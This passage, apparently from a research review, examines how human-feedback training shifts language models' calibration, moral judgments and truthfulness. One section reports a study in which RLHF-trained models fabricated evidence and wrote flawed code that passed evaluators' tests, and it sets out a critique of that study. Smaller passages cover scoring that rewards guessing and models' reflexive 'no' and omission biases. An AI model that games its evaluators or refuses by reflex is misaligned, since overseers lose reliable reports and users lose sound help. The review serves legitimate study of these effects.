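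To find out why, they took pairs of answers from a test set for reward models and added a line to each answer reporting either high confidence (7–10) or low confidence (0–3). When they compared two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with high confidence, even if the answer was the worse one in its original pair. When the better answer reported low confidence and the worse one high confidence, the reward models preferred the worse answer much more often than they had without the added lines.

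Raters' preference for assertive answers could explain this, but only indirectly. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence ratings. Few raters can therefore have chosen between a rating of 9 and a rating of 2, so the reward models must have generalized from some other preference, perhaps one for an assured tone. The experiments also don't separate human labels from AI ones.

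Ordinary RLHF had mixed effects on calibration, though this bias would suggest a clear one. Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse, but across six datasets, each tested with and without written reasoning, the ECE of stated confidence fell in nine of twelve comparisons for Llama-3-8B and rose in most for Mistral-7B. Part of Llama's improvement came from better answers. On school mathematics with written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, and its ECE fell from 44 points to 26. Both ECE figures nearly equal the model's error rate, as they would if it reported almost complete confidence in every answer. The SFT model was therefore already about as overconfident as it could be on this test.

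The reward bias had a clearer effect when the model had to state its confidence during training. Leng and colleagues added this request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and scored the replies with the ordinary reward model. The ECE rose in nine of the twelve Llama comparisons. They repeated the training with a corrected reward model, trained to score high confidence higher on chosen answers and low confidence higher on rejected ones. On the commonsense questions, the ECE was 21 points before RLHF, 22 after RLHF with the ordinary reward model and 12 with the corrected one. The two trained versions were almost equally accurate and were trained on the same kind of prompts, so the difference probably came from how the reward models scored confidence.

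Their second correction keeps the ordinary reward model but removes the confidence rating before scoring an answer. If $\hat r$ is the resulting score, $\bar r$ a running average of recent scores and $s$ the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward becomes

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\left(s - \tfrac12\right)$$

Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 if the model reports 90% confidence, but only 1.2 if it reports 20%. An answer that scores 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 20%, so reporting low confidence is better rewarded. Training with this reward reduced Llama's ECE on the commonsense questions to 5 points, which means its confidence matched its accuracy more closely overall. The AUC stayed at 0.58, the same as after ordinary RLHF, so the model was no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

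### Scoring that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation for overconfident mistakes that does not depend on raters' tastes. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores none. If a wrong answer instead lost $c$ points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded $c/(1+c)$, which is 75% for a three-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers teach models to guess by optimizing them for benchmarks without such a penalty.

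Kalai and colleagues trace models' false answers to pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. The model can still be well calibrated if it spreads its probability over many dates, even though it writes only one. On this account, the model never had a better judgment about the birthday for raters to corrupt, but post-training should have taught it to say when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

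Their argument explains why models answer when they should abstain. It does not directly explain the results from multiple-choice tests, because these usually have no option to abstain and a model could guess while giving its guess a low probability. However, rewarding right answers can also inflate probabilities, even when the grader makes no mistakes and has no preference for confidence. Suppose that on some kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model gives them those probabilities. The grader awards one point for a right answer, so A earns 0.6 points on average and B earns 0.4. In the formula for the best RLHF policy, with an optimization strength of 10, training multiplies the odds of A by $e^{10 \times 0.2}$, or about 7.4. The model now gives A a probability of 92%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

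The two explanations also overlap. Hosking and colleagues found that raters dislike refusals, and a rater who gives "I don't know" the lowest score rewards guessing, as a benchmark does.

An experiment could separate the effects of benchmark scoring and raters' tastes by training copies of one SFT model on the same prompts with different rewards. One copy would learn from human preferences, a second from an answer key that awards one point for a correct answer and none otherwise, and a third from an answer key that also penalizes wrong answers. If benchmark scoring is mainly responsible for overconfidence, the second copy should become about as overconfident as the first, and the third should abstain more. If raters' tastes are mainly responsible, the first copy should be the most overconfident, particularly in its stated certainty. The experiment would need to measure abstention separately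 from confidence in the answers given. It would also help to show raters answers that differ only in stated confidence, since Leng and colleagues ran that test on reward models and not on people.

Leng and colleagues changed a reward model's preference for confidence without giving it an answer key, and calibration improved. This suggests that biased rewards can contribute to overconfidence in what models say. For answer probabilities, the available comparisons fit either explanation.

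### Wrong answers that pass inspection

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

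They first trained models on example answers, using Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming, and then applied RLHF. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on human judgments of similar arguments and another on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, imitating evaluators in a pilot study who typically wrote two or three simple tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.63).

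The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without saying which was which. They sampled 250 questions for each task. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, and the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
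|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs evaluators approved | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Outputs actually correct | little or no gain | little or no gain | little or no gain |
| Evaluators' wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved (false-positive rate) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the first reward model, the readers did worse than chance. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so they don't simply reflect a change in which questions it got wrong. The programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes. Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF.

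After feedback, the model invented more plausible evidence in its arguments and contradicted itself less. In one case it made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one example, the program from before feedback passed 58% of the official tests and the one from after passed 27%, but only the later program passed the evaluator's tests. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, accuracy improved and the model misled evaluators far less often.

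In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that this study was a realistic test of RLHF. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were not given the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training received a shortened version of the story, and GPT-4o classified 86–88% of these versions as missing information needed to answer the question. One starting model chose answer B 88.5% of the time. For programming, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

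They then reran the Chatbot Arena version of the reading experiment. With the original setup, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. Next, they gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but hid the story again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the story therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy.

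This is strong evidence that we can learn little from the original reading experiment about RLHF with adequately informed reward models. But Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong, and only human evaluators could show whether it had. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but question how strongly the original experiment demonstrates this.

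According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers consider the limited information part of the design, since people checking answers also lack time to read everything. That is true of some annotation work, and it matches the theory of Lang and colleagues about raters who see only part of what happened. But the original paper does not mention this restriction, and the reward models had less information than the evaluators, who could search the passage for three minutes. The reading results are best understood as showing what happens when the judge can't check the evidence. This criticism applies less to the programming result, because most problem descriptions were complete and the reward came from running the code. However, the training used no human ratings, so the result shows the effect of checks like those people make, not of people's actual choices.

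*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that misleading language and high ratings rose together. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers. On one benchmark, the model used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). Weasel words are vague, so a preference for assertive answers can't fully explain the increase.

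### Recovering the better-calibrated judgment

Inflated probabilities can often be reversed. Suppose training sharpens a model's answers as in the example with the accurate grader, so that answers with a 55%, 60%, 70% and 90% chance of being right now have probabilities of 77%, 92%, 99% and nearly 100%. Their order is unchanged, and dividing the log-odds of every answer by six gives 55%, 60%, 69% and 85%, which are close to the original values. This correction is called temperature scaling. Choosing the divisor requires some questions with known answers, and the correction can't restore information about which answers are more reliable if training has removed it.

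A model's stated confidence contains less useful information to recover. In the SFT models that Leng and colleagues tested, its AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones never exceeded 0.65 and was often close to 0.5, the level of chance. Rescaling scores that barely separate the two can lower the expected calibration error (ECE), but it won't help a user decide which answers to check.

Hu and colleagues recovered calibration by mixing the weights of a base model with those of its released version, without further training. They used a mixing coefficient that runs from 0 for the base model to 1 for the released model. For Llama-3.1-8B, a coefficient of 0.9 reduced the expected calibration error on a set of reasoning tasks from the released model's 20 points to 7, while accuracy was 51.0%, compared with 50.7% for the released model. On GPQA, a coefficient of 0.7 reduced the error from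 32 points to 6.5, and the mixture was more accurate than both the base and released models. For the larger Gemma models, the best mixtures also scored more than four points higher on MMLU-Pro than the released versions.

The method mixes the base model back in, so it doesn't prove that the released model had kept the better judgment. It also needs the weights of both, which outsiders don't have for closed models. Hu and colleagues found that toxic output increased as the mixture moved towards the base model, so the method undid some of the benefits of post-training.

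More direct evidence comes from asking finished models to check their own claims. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that often led them to give a wrong answer and then defend it with false claims. When the researchers presented those claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 87%. These models are now old, and the percentages count only mistakes, so they don't show how often the models would have rejected true claims. Still, the results suggest that a model can defend a statement in one context and judge it correctly in another.

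Wen and colleagues had less success when they looked for such a judgment inside their own model. They used a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The probe detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the programs written after RLHF. It may have missed a signal that another method could find. But in the reading task, the model trained mostly on questions whose answers were in parts of the story it was never shown, so it had no better judgment to recover for those questions.

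## Moral judgments before and after feedback

Researchers can test a model's moral judgments without an answer key by asking the same question in different words. A model that reverses its verdict must be wrong at least once, whichever verdict is right. Other changes are harder to assess. If feedback moves a model towards one group's opinions, people will see that as a correction or a corruption depending on whether they share those opinions.

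### "No" to both versions of a question

According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a language model will often answer no when asked whether to leave an important call to help a roommate with a serious problem, and also when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. The article uses this example to explain the findings of Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*.

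*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four experiments. In the first, researchers gave 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices, to 285 people from a representative US sample and to four assistants (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1). The models recommended doing nothing more often than the people did, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. They also leaned towards answering "no", even when a change of wording reversed what "no" meant. The same two biases appeared in a second experiment, with 474 new participants and logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas, and in a third that used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Changes in wording affected people's answers somewhat and the models' answers far more.

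Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, shows how to separate a model's verdict from its preference for a word. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model favours helping the roommate when "yes" means helping, and $p_-$ the probability that it favours helping when "no" means helping. Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Here $z$ is the model's stance, from −1 (always against helping) to 1 (always for it), and $b$ is its bias towards answering "yes". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model says "yes" to leaving the call 20% of the time and "no" to staying on it 70% of the time. Its stance is −0.10, nearly neutral, but $b$ is −0.50, a strong bias towards "no". Someone who asked only the first question would therefore conclude that the model opposes helping, while someone who asked only the second would conclude that it favours helping.

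If the two options are the only ones, as in the roommate example, a pull toward "no" is an error on any moral view. Some other questions let a person consistently answer "no" both times. The person may think that both ways out of a dilemma are wrong, or may neither approve nor oppose a policy because they have no opinion about it.

Omission bias is more debatable, because people show it too and many moral traditions treat causing harm as worse than allowing it. But the models preferred inaction whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, so respect for moral rules can't fully explain their caution. In nine problems from the first experiment that set self-interest against the good of a group, the models were more altruistic than the participants, which many people would call an improvement.

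### What chat training changed in Llama 3.1

The fourth experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version, and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Centaur's results show that fine-tuning on human data doesn't automatically produce these biases. Maier told Dolan that they came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. He also argued that people's ratings of answers are not enough to detect such biases.

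The way raters work supports his second point. A rater compares two answers to the same prompt, so they never see that the model also says no to the opposite question. Each "no" may look sensibly cautious by itself. Ratings could therefore have failed to remove the contradiction without causing it. The chat version had also learned from example answers, and the experiment can't separate their influence from that of preference training.

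The base model's apparent lack of bias also needs caution, because hesitancy can hide a bias. Huang models the chance of favouring a course of action as

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's stance, $m$ is the pull of the wording and $s$ is how hesitant the model is. Take a neutral stance and a pull of −0.3. A decisive model, with $s$ at 0.2, favours helping 18% of the time under one wording and 82% under the other. A hesitant model, with $s$ at 2, favours helping 46% and 54% of the time, although the pull is the same. Yao and colleagues found that post-training makes models much more decisive on exam questions. If it does the same for moral dilemmas, chat training may have exposed a pull towards "no" that Llama's base model already had. Huang tested only released assistants, so this remains a conjecture.

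### A word, a place on the page or a verdict

Models may lean towards "no" because they favour the word itself, because of its position on the page, or because they tend to reject proposals. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) provides evidence for the first explanation. It found that models leaned towards "no" whether that answer meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing the neutral options A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as simple as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about the moral preferences of language models do not hold up.

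To separate the three explanations, Huang ran 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 moral dilemmas. The prompts varied which option came first and whether the question asked about approval or opposition. Some replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered without reasoning first, its total pull was −0.91, close to the maximum of −1. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a preference for the option printed second accounted for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model showed no clear tendency to reject what the question proposed.

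GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, showed nearly the opposite pattern. Its answers hardly changed when Huang reversed the question (−0.08), but with neutral labels it leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.42. Only reversing the questions would miss this model's largest bias. Newer models therefore don't all lean towards "no". Asking for more reasoning changed the biases but didn't reliably remove them.

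The models' underlying verdicts were steadier than their yes-or-no answers. Huang also had each model rate the two courses of action on numerical scales, in 24 ways. The stances varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent forms, on the same scale from −1 to 1. The models also stated their decisions in free text, which another model classified, and these classifications had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings. If the same is true of Llama 3.1, its chat training mainly corrupted how the model reports a verdict, and a developer could recover the verdict by asking differently. A user who asks a single yes-or-no question would still get unreliable advice.

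### Harmful side effects and intention

Post-training can also make a model's judgments more like people's, including where people's judgments are questionable. One example is the Knobe effect, in which people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is beneficial, even if the person who caused it had the same intention in both cases.

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) looks for this effect in base models and their post-trained versions. It uses 80 short scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a beneficial one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates how intentionally Bill caused the deaths on a scale from 0 to 10. Each model rated every scenario 283 times, and the table gives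 the average ratings.

| Model | Base: harmful | Base: beneficial | Base: gap | Post-trained: harmful | Post-trained: beneficial | Post-trained: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

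In two smaller models, the gap grew from about zero to 1.70 (Llama-3.2-1B) and 3.08 (Gemma-2-2B). Raimondi and colleagues cite a study in which 22 people rated harmful side effects at 7.62 and beneficial ones at 4.47, a gap of 3.15. The comparison with the models is rough because those participants judged only 20 of the 80 scenarios. By this measure, post-training brought five of the six models closer to human judgment, but the largest model overshot, ending with a gap nearly twice the human one.

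Whether this is a corruption depends on what "intentional" means. If the word describes only what a person was trying to do, Bill's intention would be the same if his gadget helped babies, and rating the two cases differently is a mistake. If people are right to take the badness of an outcome into account, the base models' nearly equal ratings left out a relevant factor. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* similarly argues that some cognitive biases serve people well, so anyone who wants to remove biases from a model must first decide which ones to keep. Unlike the two answers about the roommate, the two ratings don't contradict each other, because the outcomes differ. Post-training made most of these models' ratings more like people's, but less consistent if intention depends only on a person's aims.

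The base models also may not have judged impartially before fine-tuning. Their average ratings all lie between 3.5 and 5.6, which could mean that the scenario had little effect on the numbers they produced. The prompt gave no sample ratings, and base models often need examples before their answers reflect what they learned in training. Raimondi and colleagues also found that the base models' internal activity differed little between harmful and beneficial scenarios, which they take as further evidence that fine-tuning introduced the effect.

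But Liga and colleagues tested several models, including the same Llama base model, and found that each one, base or post-trained, has attention heads that it uses both for moral verdicts and for other judgments of conduct, such as those about manners or prudence. Removing these heads reduced how strongly the models distinguished acceptable from unacceptable scenarios in the ETHICS benchmark by 37–39%, compared with 1–3% for removing ten random heads. A base model that separates good conduct from bad in ordinary sentences probably also distinguishes harming babies from helping them. The rating task may have failed to elicit that judgment.

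### Removing the Knobe effect from a trained model

Raimondi and colleagues traced the effect to the middle and later layers of the post-trained models, where internal activity differed most between harmful and beneficial scenarios. They then ran each scenario through the base and post-trained versions of a model. At one layer, they replaced the post-trained model's activity with the base model's and let the remaining post-trained layers produce the rating. When they used the best layer, the gap fell to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B.

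Replacing one layer's activity with the base model's can't trace the effect to that layer alone. The activity depends on all the layers before it, so replacing it also undoes the effects of post-training on those layers. If the base model's activity barely distinguishes the scenarios, the later layers may also have too little information to rate them differently, whether for good or bad reasons.

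The replacement also undid some improvements. Accuracy averaged over four benchmarks fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points, but individual scores changed more. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, fell from 56% to 46%, most of the way back to the base model's 43%. Its score on MMLU's academic questions rose by about six points, which offset much of that loss in the average.

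The models could have learned the Knobe effect from human raters, since people show it themselves. They could also have learned it from example answers, whether people or AI models trained on human text wrote them. Raimondi and colleagues can't separate the effects of the two stages, but they cite work by Itzhak and colleagues in which instruction tuning, a form of SFT, produced cognitive biases that base models lacked. Example answers are therefore at least as plausible a cause as ratings.

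### Stances set by example answers

Bhatia and colleagues found that most of the change in a model's stance on public issues happens during SFT, and that the direction depends on the dataset. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, whose answers come from GPT-3.5, made it much more neutral on immigration. Training the same model instead on Alpaca, a set of AI-generated instructions and answers, raised its share of supportive answers by 15 percentage points and hardly changed its neutral share. These shifts match the leanings of the datasets. In a sample of examples related to the test questions, the researchers classified 72.3% of those from WildChat as neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca as supportive.

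Developers use both datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, not to give it opinions about immigration. AI-written examples probably caused these shifts. Human ratings could have contributed only indirectly, by shaping the models that wrote those examples. Neither shift is in itself a correction or a corruption, because some people think an assistant should stay neutral on immigration and others see neutrality as evasion.

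The two preference datasets allow a rough comparison of human labels (HH-RLHF) and AI labels (UltraFeedback). Neither changed the small Llama model's stance on abortion much. Some changes on other topics were larger, such as a 20-point rise in support for climate action after training on UltraFeedback with the standard form of RLHF. Because an AI system produced those ratings, human raters can't have directly caused that rise.

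The model's starting point limited what preference training could do, even when artificial labels consistently favoured one side. DPO strongly amplified a stance that was already common after SFT, but moved the model only part of the way towards a rare one. This fits Shapira and colleagues' theory that training has little effect on an answer the model almost never gives, unless optimization is strong. Raters therefore have less influence when they try to correct a moral view the model consistently expresses than when they reinforce one it already expresses.

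### Values that reward models inherit

Some of the values that a model learns during RLHF may not come from raters. Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model to predict raters' choices, so its scores may still reflect the original model's values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this with ten leading public reward models, some built on Llama and others on Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each reward model gave every item in its vocabulary.

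In earlier work, Christian and colleagues noticed that a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based one preferred versions of "Freedom". The same developer trained both on the same preference data. The new study found a similar pattern across 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about communion, such as "love" and "friends", higher. On average, five of the ten top-scoring words for Gemma-based models were about communion and none were about agency. For Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were about communion and 2.3 were about agency.

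The pattern reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing ever, which suggests that the scores reflected values. It did not reverse for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, so the differences on those words may show only that a reward model gives certain words higher scores whatever the question.

To find where the difference began, Christian and colleagues looked at the language models underneath. The pretrained versions of a small Llama and a small Gemma model already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to the words. The researchers also turned the formula for the best RLHF policy around. If training multiplies an answer's old probability by a weight that depends on its reward, then comparing the probabilities before and after reveals the reward:

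$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi_2(y|x)}{\pi_1(y|x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. The formula works for any two models, even if neither came from the other, so it can describe an imaginary reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Christian and colleagues gave more weight to words that at least one of the models was likely to use. In their main comparison, "Freedom" then had the highest reward, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of post-trained Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the difference generally grew with model size.

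Preference data can reduce the inherited difference. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. When they varied the amount of data, removing most of the difference took about 100,000 comparisons. That amount still left a gap between Qwen-based reward models and the other two families. Another group's reward models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that group's training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model. Murthy and colleagues tracked value trade-offs through RLHF and similarly found that the differences between base models were largest at the start and narrowed without disappearing.

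The Bradley–Terry model helps explain why these values persist. It learns only from differences between the two answers in a pair. If raters seldom choose between an answer that appeals to freedom and one that appeals to love, their choices provide little evidence of how the reward model should rank the two, so it can keep its starting values. A developer could then mistake a value inherited from pretraining for one that raters hold.

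Most of this evidence concerns one-word answers, and the researchers trained only reward models with two or three billion parameters. They started from post-trained language models, so the reward models may also have inherited some effects of earlier feedback. The experiments varied the source and amount of preference data but didn't separate human labels from AI ones. Neither freedom nor love is a wrong answer to the question, so a narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement.

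### Whose opinions the finished models express

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues compared language models with US survey respondents and confirmed earlier observations that some models tuned on human feedback leaned left. Those models are now old, and Bhatia and colleagues point out that comparing finished models with polls shows little about when or why the models acquired their opinions.

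Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found a similar lean in later models. He gave 21 models from six companies short descriptions of bad behaviour that a nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated for severity. One description of disloyalty, for example, was of an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the Americans had, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. Within a company, larger and more capable models usually differed more from the human ratings.

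Moral psychologists associate stronger concern for care and fairness with liberals, and more equal weighting of the five main foundations with conservatives. Distance from the average American is a poor measure of a model's error, because the average combines the views of people who disagree on the questions the comparison is supposed to settle. Someone who thinks loyalty matters less than honesty would consider the models' ratings better than the public's. Kirgis suggests that developers may have produced the loyalty result by training for honesty, since loyalty and honesty conflict in many of the loyalty cases.

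The study included no base models, so it can't show whether pretraining, example answers or ratings caused the differences. Kirgis notes that models from the same company tend to resemble one another, which is consistent with an effect of post-training. But companies may also use similar pretraining text across their models, and Christian and colleagues found that pretraining alone can produce lasting differences between model families.

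Polls provide a firmer standard for judging a model's estimates of what other people believe. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of non-Western ones. People can agree that such an estimate is wrong even if they disagree about the values themselves. Researchers could therefore test the effect of feedback by putting the same questions to base models and to versions trained on ratings from different countries.

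## Gaps in pretrained models that human feedback closed

The case that human feedback corrects a model's judgment is strongest for faults that hardly anyone wants in a model, such as ignoring requests, repeating myths or inventing facts. People disagree, by contrast, about how much loyalty or freedom matters.

### What base models get wrong by default

A base model may treat a request as the opening of a document. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, to write a short story in French about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) list other behaviors of base models, such as repeating the question or adding background instead of answering.

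Pretrained models can also learn to repeat popular myths, because people often repeat them in writing and learning them can make a model better at predicting text. The benchmark TruthfulQA measures this with questions that many people answer wrongly, including some chosen because GPT-3 had failed them. Researchers usually count the answers that are both true and informative, since a model could avoid saying anything false by declining every question.

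Base models also tend to continue hostile text in the same tone. When they summarize a passage, they may add details that the passage doesn't contain.

### What InstructGPT repaired

Ouyang and colleagues set out to repair these faults in GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and ranked model answers. SFT used about 13,000 prompts, and the rankings covered about 33,000. The researchers then used the rankings for RLHF and called the resulting models InstructGPT. These models are long obsolete, but they are a better test of what human ratings can do than OLMo 3 and Tülu-3, whose preference labels came from AI systems.

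The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. InstructGPT also won about 73% of the time against the SFT model, the comparison that best isolates the effect of the ratings. The contractors' own taste can't fully explain these results, because people who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

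On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time, compared with 41%). This comparison reflects both training stages, so training on example answers may have produced much of the improvement.

The gain in truthfulness is harder to judge. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results they call the improvement small, though significant. One version of the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When a prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to decline rather than state a falsehood, while GPT-3 was worse at this. Raimondi and colleagues found a similar gap in TruthfulQA scores for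 Mistral-7B, a newer model. These results do not show that the models became better calibrated.

Some repairs introduced new faults. When Ouyang and colleagues asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 answered that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in because pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT replied that no one could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had instructed the contractors to reward epistemic humility. Hosking and colleagues found that raters tend to prefer assertive answers, so instructions may be able to push ratings too far the other way.

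InstructGPT also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it cited unnamed experts who believed that a sock helps the brain recover. Ouyang and colleagues think this happened because few training prompts contained false premises. If so, the contractors had little chance to correct the fault.

Training also lowered scores on some older tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning reversed most of this loss, and the contractors liked the answers just as much.

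### Avoiding harm when asked

Human feedback reduced toxic output only when the model was instructed to be respectful. Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT openings from web text, many of them hostile, and measured the toxicity of the continuations. With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without the instruction, the two were about equally toxic, and when the instruction asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Post-training had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones, without making it avoid abusive language in general.

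InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 when tested for stereotypes. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in the group they mention, and counted a model as unbiased if it assigned both the same probability. Instructing InstructGPT to be respectful made it more biased by this measure. The researchers think it may have become more certain of its choices, whether or not those choices matched a stereotype.

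Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic similarly trained assistants to be both helpful and harmless, using the crowdworkers' comparisons in HH-RLHF. Lin and colleagues note that the Anthropic team also used a prompt with 14 examples and trained its effect into the model so that the model no longer needed the prompt.

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell et al., 2023) tested whether models trained with RLHF could avoid harmful outputs when told to. In three experiments, this ability appeared at 22 billion parameters and typically improved with model size and further RLHF. The researchers attribute it to the models' ability to follow instructions and to understand concepts such as stereotyping and discrimination. A model could learn these concepts from text alone, so RLHF may have helped mainly by improving how it used what it already knew.

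Other researchers dispute these findings. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) challenges the size threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes that models are not morally sensitive and cannot use outside feedback effectively when they correct themselves. If so, some apparent self-correction may come from the instruction's wording, without the model recognizing what was wrong with its first answer.

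### Teaching moral judgments with crowd labels

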